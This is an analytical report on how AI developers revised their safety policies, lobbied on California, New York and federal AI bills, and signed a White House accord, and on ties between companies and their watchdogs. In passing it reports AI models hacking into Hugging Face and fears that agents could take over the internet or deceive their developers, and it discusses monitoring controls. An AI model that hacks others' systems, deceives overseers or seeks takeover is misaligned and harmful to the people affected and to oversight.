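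From the start, the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, traces how those circumstances widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to do so in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards without an emergency if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then press the American government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many people who relied on the policy seem not to have noticed it.

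Anthropic also changed smaller rules when it had trouble meeting them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the policy's first year. For instance, it completed one round of tests three days late and ran other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. Outsiders could not easily have discovered the late tests, so Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

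In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models that needed the level below. The policy's change log explains this decision, but the summary on the web page omits it. In May 2025, shortly before first activating its ASL-3 safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

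Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No general commitment; delays promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels set out for two steps beyond current abilities | Safeguards set out for the next step only |
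| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A commitment by Anthropic once models reach a certain ability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A single, higher threshold; the written case becomes a recommendation |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Kept, whatever competitors do |
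| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept the officer who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for staff complaints, and the yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers, along with references to cyberattacks, and gave no reason in the policy.

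On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on that judgment alone. Anthropic had not broken the rule, but version 3.0 removed the threshold when the company could no longer be confident that its model was below it.

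Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced version 3.0. It said the thresholds had proved far vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for a single company. It cited researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who consider protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was certain to meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

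Anthropic's central argument is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise in advance, rather than using the escape clause it had written in 2024, which depended on what a competitor had done or was about to do.

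Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stresses the old rule's effect on people's judgment. He thought models might cross the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to build defenses against state hackers by then without stopping development, possibly for years, and he did not think Anthropic should stop alone. Everyone who had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold knew the consequences of a "yes", which is the pressure he described in the remark quoted earlier. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. One such goal in the old policy was to make models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons, and he credits it with getting many teams to cooperate on defenses that the company would not otherwise have built.

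Karnofsky's argument about pressure is persuasive, but it counts against letting a company judge its own models as much as it counts against the pause. Anthropic dropped the pause but continued to judge its own models. If an independent body had decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's staff would have had less opportunity to bias the decision.

The harshest critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people chose jobs because of this. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, though he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression and failed to correct it. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient",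 because investors paying for enormous training runs would not tolerate the cost. They were right about the pause, but Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards even though they were also inconvenient.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report that admits to the danger will not cause the outcry that a broken pause commitment would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. If competition is the real obstacle, they argue, the company should push harder for regulation.

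On the other side, they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the commitment, it could have paused, which it believed would leave the frontier to less careful companies, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Admitting that it would not pause seemed better to them than either option. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed.

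This defense is most convincing to readers who already expected nothing from the pause. Readers who had believed in it lost a promise they could check against events and got a promise of better information, most of which Anthropic writes itself. Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and the company has removed important material from the public version.

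### What remains of the commitment

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) redefined the threshold for automated AI research and made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews. In May, it revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

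Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, still contains two promises to delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation Anthropic says it expects. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

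The same version made these promises harder to trigger. Under the April wording, a model could count as highly capable if AI was advancing twice as fast as it would have without AI's help. That included a case in which progress would have slowed to half its usual speed but AI systems doing research kept it steady. Anthropic announced in July that it would not count this case, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration and steady progress is not acceleration. The reasoning is respectable and the company published it, but a reader would have to compare several versions to see that the change also narrows what is left of the pause commitment.

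In November 2026 Anthropic held back a model though no rule required it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safeguards could keep up. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay is to last six weeks, or longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

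The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down for safety. But it is a much smaller step than the old commitment required, because it is short and applies only to release, whereas the old commitment also covered training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company's shares jumped on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect Anthropic to lose the market to a competitor in six weeks. A pause of years, which is what Karnofsky feared, would be different. Outsiders also have no standard for judging whether Anthropic ends the delay too soon, because the only published test is whether the company is satisfied.

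### What a list of cases can show

The Midas Project raised four of these cases and logged the fifth. It looks for broken promises, so it has little reason to record the ones companies keep. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic set that goal and graded itself, so this is weak evidence of good conduct, but a fair count would include it. Five accusations cannot show how often companies break their word. Measuring that would require checking the same promises for every model the companies released in a given year, whether or not anything looked wrong.

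The list also leaves out companies that publish little. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting its risk tiers only because OpenAI had written that it would assign them.

The companies' replies are more informative than the number of cases. OpenAI did not deny that it had rated its coding model High, and xAI did not deny the score of 71.9%, but both argued that the rule did not cover the model in question. Google argued that an old evaluation covered a new release. These frameworks are fairly clear about what happens once a threshold applies, but much less clear about which models it applies to and who decides. A watchdog reading a new framework could ask the company about those points before the next release, when the company does not yet know which answer will suit it.

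It is unclear who could rule on most of these disputes. xAI released its coding model before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The two accusations against OpenAI do fall under SB 53, but only the Attorney General can bring them to court. A court case could settle what OpenAI meant by its framework. If OpenAI always meant its misalignment safeguards to depend on long-range autonomy, its drafts and emails from early 2025 should show it, and the Attorney General could demand them. The Midas Project has only the published framework and a note OpenAI wrote ten months later.

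## What companies that warn have done about regulation

AI companies often explain a weakened promise by pointing to competitors that have promised less. A law would bind those competitors too, so a company that fears catastrophe and blames competition for its own risk-taking ought to welcome one. Governments have proposed enough rules since 2023 that we can check whether companies have done so by looking at their letters, lobbying and donations.

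### OpenAI: licences in principle, objections in practice

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of ability and revoke the licences of developers that ignored safety standards. O'Brien and Miller reported that in July Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models".

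OpenAI had meanwhile been asking European officials for lighter rules. In September 2022 it sent the EU a paper about the draft AI Act, according to documents that TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests and reported on in June 2023. OpenAI objected to wording that might have classed general-purpose systems as "high risk" and so subjected them to some of the law's strictest duties. It argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The version the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not class such systems as high risk by default. OpenAI had asked Europe to regulate uses of AI, while Altman asked the Senate to regulate the models themselves, though OpenAI could say that GPT-3 was far too weak to need one of Altman's licences.

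California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

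Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress had not passed any. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

The company made a similar request when Wiener tried again with SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom from OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have met California's requirements before the Legislature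 had finished writing them. Lehane reasonably argued that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. But while the EU's code is backed by law, the request would also have let a developer satisfy state law through a voluntary agreement with the federal centre, and the letter set no minimum for what that agreement had to contain.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It later backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois. On 21 August 2026, a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it became the first major developer to ask California to make SB 53 stricter. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's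 security and compromise confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face attack but would leave out a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to many policymakers. The Legislature had only days left in its session, and Politico said it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes passed in time.

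### Anthropic on the same bills

Anthropic has supported more regulation than OpenAI, and usually sooner, but it also weakened SB 1047. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. It asked him to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from suing a developer over a poor safety plan unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this.

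It is odd for a company that worries about irreversible disasters to ask the state to wait for one before suing. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should hold companies responsible for results rather than prescribe methods. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a similar account of those years. He thought early legislation would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic pressed for transparency first.

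In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, before its final passage. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act, although his co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

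| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Vetoed |
| Ban on state AI laws, Congress (2025) | Had asked for federal protection from state laws | Opposed the ban | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Asked to comply by other means; supported it once signed | Endorsed before passage | Signed |
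| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Supported | Supported, after early doubts | Signed |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Supported | Supported | Passed |

Amodei went much further in the 2026 essay, proposing that independent testers check every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the rest. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as it can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal to this effect and promised it "substantial financial backing". Amodei was asking for more than SB 1047, the bill Anthropic had hesitated over two years earlier, which would not have required a government agency to approve a model before release.

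### Proposals to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) gave two reasons for taking up the idea. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved AI agents might do, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the whole internet.

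Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, which lets outsiders observe its work but does not slow that work down. The other two depend on competitors and governments, and Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. His proposal therefore does not restore the unilateral pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February.

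In the November sequel, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A numerical limit would be easier to check than a promise to be careful. Anthropic, the other company most vocal about slowing down, agrees with the principle but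 not yet with the measure. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its own Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

### What the companies and their owners paid for

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to federal disclosures. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period, and Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. The disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but generally not whether it supported or opposed them, so letters such as Lehane's and Kwon's are more useful to a watchdog.

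In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It favors a single national policy over differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not strictly OpenAI's. But OpenAI later supported the RAISE Act while its president was funding the effort to defeat Bores.

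In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The donation is better evidence of its position than any essay because it cost more, but it is a small sacrifice for a company planning a share offering at a valuation above $2 trillion. Meta has launched two super PACs to help elect politicians friendly to the industry, according to Built In's *Meta Is Spending Millions to Bend America's AI Policy to Its Will*.

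In May 2026 the White House shelved an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had talked officials out of it by telephone, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. One source said OpenAI had supported the order. If the sources are right, Musk helped stop a milder measure than SB 1047, even though he had supported that bill and warned about AI's dangers.

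President Trump signed an order on AI models in June. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the tests deciding which models the order covers may be classified, and that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the resulting framework. In mid-August, Zuckerberg called Trump with concerns about a proposed national AI regulator, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. After that, the two remaining options were a body funded by the companies it would oversee and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for films.

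### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

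- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

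The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology.

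The accord's commitments give a watchdog little to check. None of the four layers sets a danger threshold or requires a company to publish anything, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. A company could hire a lenient auditor and, if the report were still critical, keep it private. Outsiders would have no way to find out. The twelve companies' safety frameworks offer more to check, even though their thresholds are vague.

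Academics were divided over the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, who thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

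The people closest to the accord also disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it a start, whereas Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Because these companies had taken opposite sides on nearly every serious bill since 2024, their agreement on this text suggests that none of them expected it to burden them much.

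### Who decides what gets discussed

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation, meaning bend it to serve private interests over the public's. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. They also mentioned direct advocacy (13 experts), influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), the industry's social prestige (7), and its influence on the media (7).

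These figures show how many of the 17 experts thought of each channel, not how well it works, and so small a group cannot represent the whole field. The interviews also predate the super PACs and the accord. But later events fit the most common answer. By late August 2026, officials were choosing between two forms of industry self-regulation, so the companies no longer needed to win a vote against anything stricter.

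Acknowledging the danger may help a company gain access to policymakers, because an executive who describes the danger seems a natural person to ask about the remedy. But it isn't necessary, because Zuckerberg had at least as much access as Amodei.

### Warnings as marketing

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. He was writing about academics and journalists, but others have since applied the idea to AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise salvation through AI and people who fear extinction from it both believe it is enormously powerful, and that both draw attention away from what the products do badly now.

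The strongest form of the argument is that a warning is the cheapest advertising an AI company can buy. Investors hear that the product may be the most important ever made, and officials hear that only its makers understand it. This can work even if the speaker isn't lying. When OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that the company could call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for holding them back.

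If warnings are marketing, companies should issue them freely while resisting any rule that would cost them money. OpenAI did this in 2023 and 2024, when it asked for licences in general terms but opposed a specific bill, SB 1047. Anthropic fits this explanation less well, because an advertiser has no need to spend $20 million on candidates who want to regulate its product, or to ask for the government to have the power to block its releases. The explanation also has trouble accounting for Meta, which sells AI to the same public and would have the same reason to exaggerate the danger, yet gives the mildest warnings.

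OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, which also weakens the claim that AI companies make up the abilities they warn about. Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms.

### Warnings as a burden on competitors

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. The investor Marc Andreessen compared AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while Baptists campaigned for it in good faith. His firm invests in AI start-ups and helped found Leading the Future, so he also has a commercial interest.

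The economics behind the charge are sound. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 2% of revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but 0.02% from one that brings in $50 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's request of August 2026. OpenAI had already paid for better monitoring, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a stricter SB 53 would make others pay as well. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said this could create a "moat" around established developers. He saw no contradiction between that and his view that the protections might be necessary.

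On this reading, large developers should support expensive rules and want them to reach small companies. The record fairly clearly contradicts the second prediction. SB 53 applies in full only to large developers, and Lehane asked Newsom to exempt smaller companies from rules that larger ones could more easily bear. The record also counts against the first prediction. SB 1047 would have been a good barrier to competitors, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

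The charge is stronger against Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, since they would make every developer adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise these proposals whenever they get in its way. But any company that believes in a precaution will adopt it before recommending it, so this pattern alone cannot distinguish self-interest from conviction. It would be more telling if Anthropic supported a rule that its competitors already met and it did not.

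### Sincere warnings in a race

The companies say they believe the warnings but cannot act on them alone. Many safety researchers agree, including some who have left the companies. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed the July letter told Dixit that OpenAI's partial pause was no substitute for government action, because only the leading companies are in a position to ease off. The employee doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

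Such a company should refuse burdens that fall on it alone but accept those that fall on all its competitors too, and its support for regulation should grow as the danger becomes more concrete. Anthropic's record since 2025 largely fits this prediction. It gave up its promise to pause alone, then asked for laws that would restrain the whole industry, and its demands became stricter as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI turned toward regulation in August 2026, right after its own accident, but it was also under investigation and facing lawsuits, which gave it good reason to look responsible.

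Competition does not explain why OpenAI earlier opposed SB 1047 and tried to soften the EU's AI Act, since both covered its competitors too. A company can reasonably object that a rule is badly drafted or that the wrong government is making it, but it should then propose something equally strict. In his letter, Lehane instead proposed a way to comply through a voluntary agreement. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails".

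Karpf suggests a version of the sincere reading that makes fewer excuses for the companies, in which Amodei's concern is real but comes second to commercial ambition, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Basu reports that Altman did delay OpenAI's offering until the company could make "confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On Karpf's view, a company supports a rule when its fear outweighs the cost, which explains both OpenAI's opposition in 2024 and its change of mind after the Hugging Face attack.

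Companies that warn more tend to accept more regulation, but the link is loose. Anthropic warns often and has backed the strictest rules, while Meta warns little and has resisted them. Musk, who has warned for longer than almost anyone, has both supported and opposed regulation, and OpenAI's position has changed far more than its warnings have. What a company asks for when a specific bill is being considered is better evidence of what it will accept than its warnings or its general support for regulation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane expects a chance to pass a national law in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives. He wants the law to include mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing, so OpenAI's letters on the bill's text will show whether it accepts a pause that someone else can order.

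## Money, staff and access between AI companies and their watchdogs

Frontier AI developers and their watchdogs often agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, which encourages ties between them. Most cancer researchers and cigarette executives lacked such ties because they disagreed about the basic facts. Some AI watchdogs used to work for the companies, some take money from the companies' investors, and some need a company's permission to see what they are supposed to check. These ties give companies a chance to influence their critics, but there is much less evidence that they have done so.

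### What tobacco money bought

The research committee that the tobacco companies promised in 1954 later became the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. A board of scientists chose most of the projects, but the industry's lawyers chose some, known as "special projects", partly with future court cases in mind.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The reviews' quality, date, subject and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

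The companies may have changed these scientists' minds, or they may have picked scientists who already doubted the danger. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show that a company can bias a field just by choosing whom to fund. In the model, scientists use different methods, some of which tend to make a product look good. The company gives grants to the scientists who use those methods, which lets them produce more studies. Newcomers copy the most productive laboratories, so the whole field drifts towards the company's view even though every scientist reports honestly. A frontier developer that decides which evaluators get access could have the same effect without asking any of them to change their reports.

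### Donors who own shares

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to assess the risks of their models. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept significant free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its research. It could pay for at least some of this access itself, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

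METR's ban covers the companies' employees but doesn't mention their investors. One of METR's supporters is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round, and his foundation has long been the largest funder of AI safety work.

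Their funding gives both donors an opportunity for influence, but nothing made public so far shows that either has used it. The institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+ and published a reviewer's complaint that the company had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry, which suggests the panel was not trying to please an Anthropic shareholder.

The sums involved may soon be much larger. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. With Anthropic valued at more than $2 trillion, even a small part of this would probably exceed the current funding of AI safety charities. A charity that hopes for such a gift has a reason to be polite years before it asks, even if donors attach no conditions. METR has ruled out accepting such gifts. Watchdogs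 without a similar rule would be wise to adopt one before the money arrives.

### People who have worked on both sides

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's pause commitment, used to run Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president.

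Paul Christiano has also moved between AI companies and their watchdogs. He worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical website, notes that OpenAI had agreed with California's Attorney General to add a director who did not also sit on the company's own board, and that Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now not on the company's board.

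Social ties are harder to list in a disclosure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw altogether. That is probably true, but so few people can evaluate frontier models that applying the standard today would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

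Movement between AI companies and their watchdogs also produces critics. Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, both quoted in earlier disputes, learned how OpenAI works by working there. A tie to a company can therefore make a person more critical of it, which there is little reason to expect from the tobacco studies. Measuring the net effect would require following many people over many years and comparing what they wrote before and after each move.

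### Agreements not to criticise

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth.

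Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. It later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

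The influence here is about as well proven as it can be, because such a clause exists only to stop people from speaking. It is unclear how much the public missed, since some of those who signed would have kept quiet anyway, out of loyalty or because they had no complaint. SB 53 now protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, but it does not oblige a company to let them talk to a journalist or a watchdog.

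### What an evaluator can learn inside

Until 2026, most outside evaluators saw only the model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model, including METR and Apollo Research, received early versions as well as the one it was about to release.

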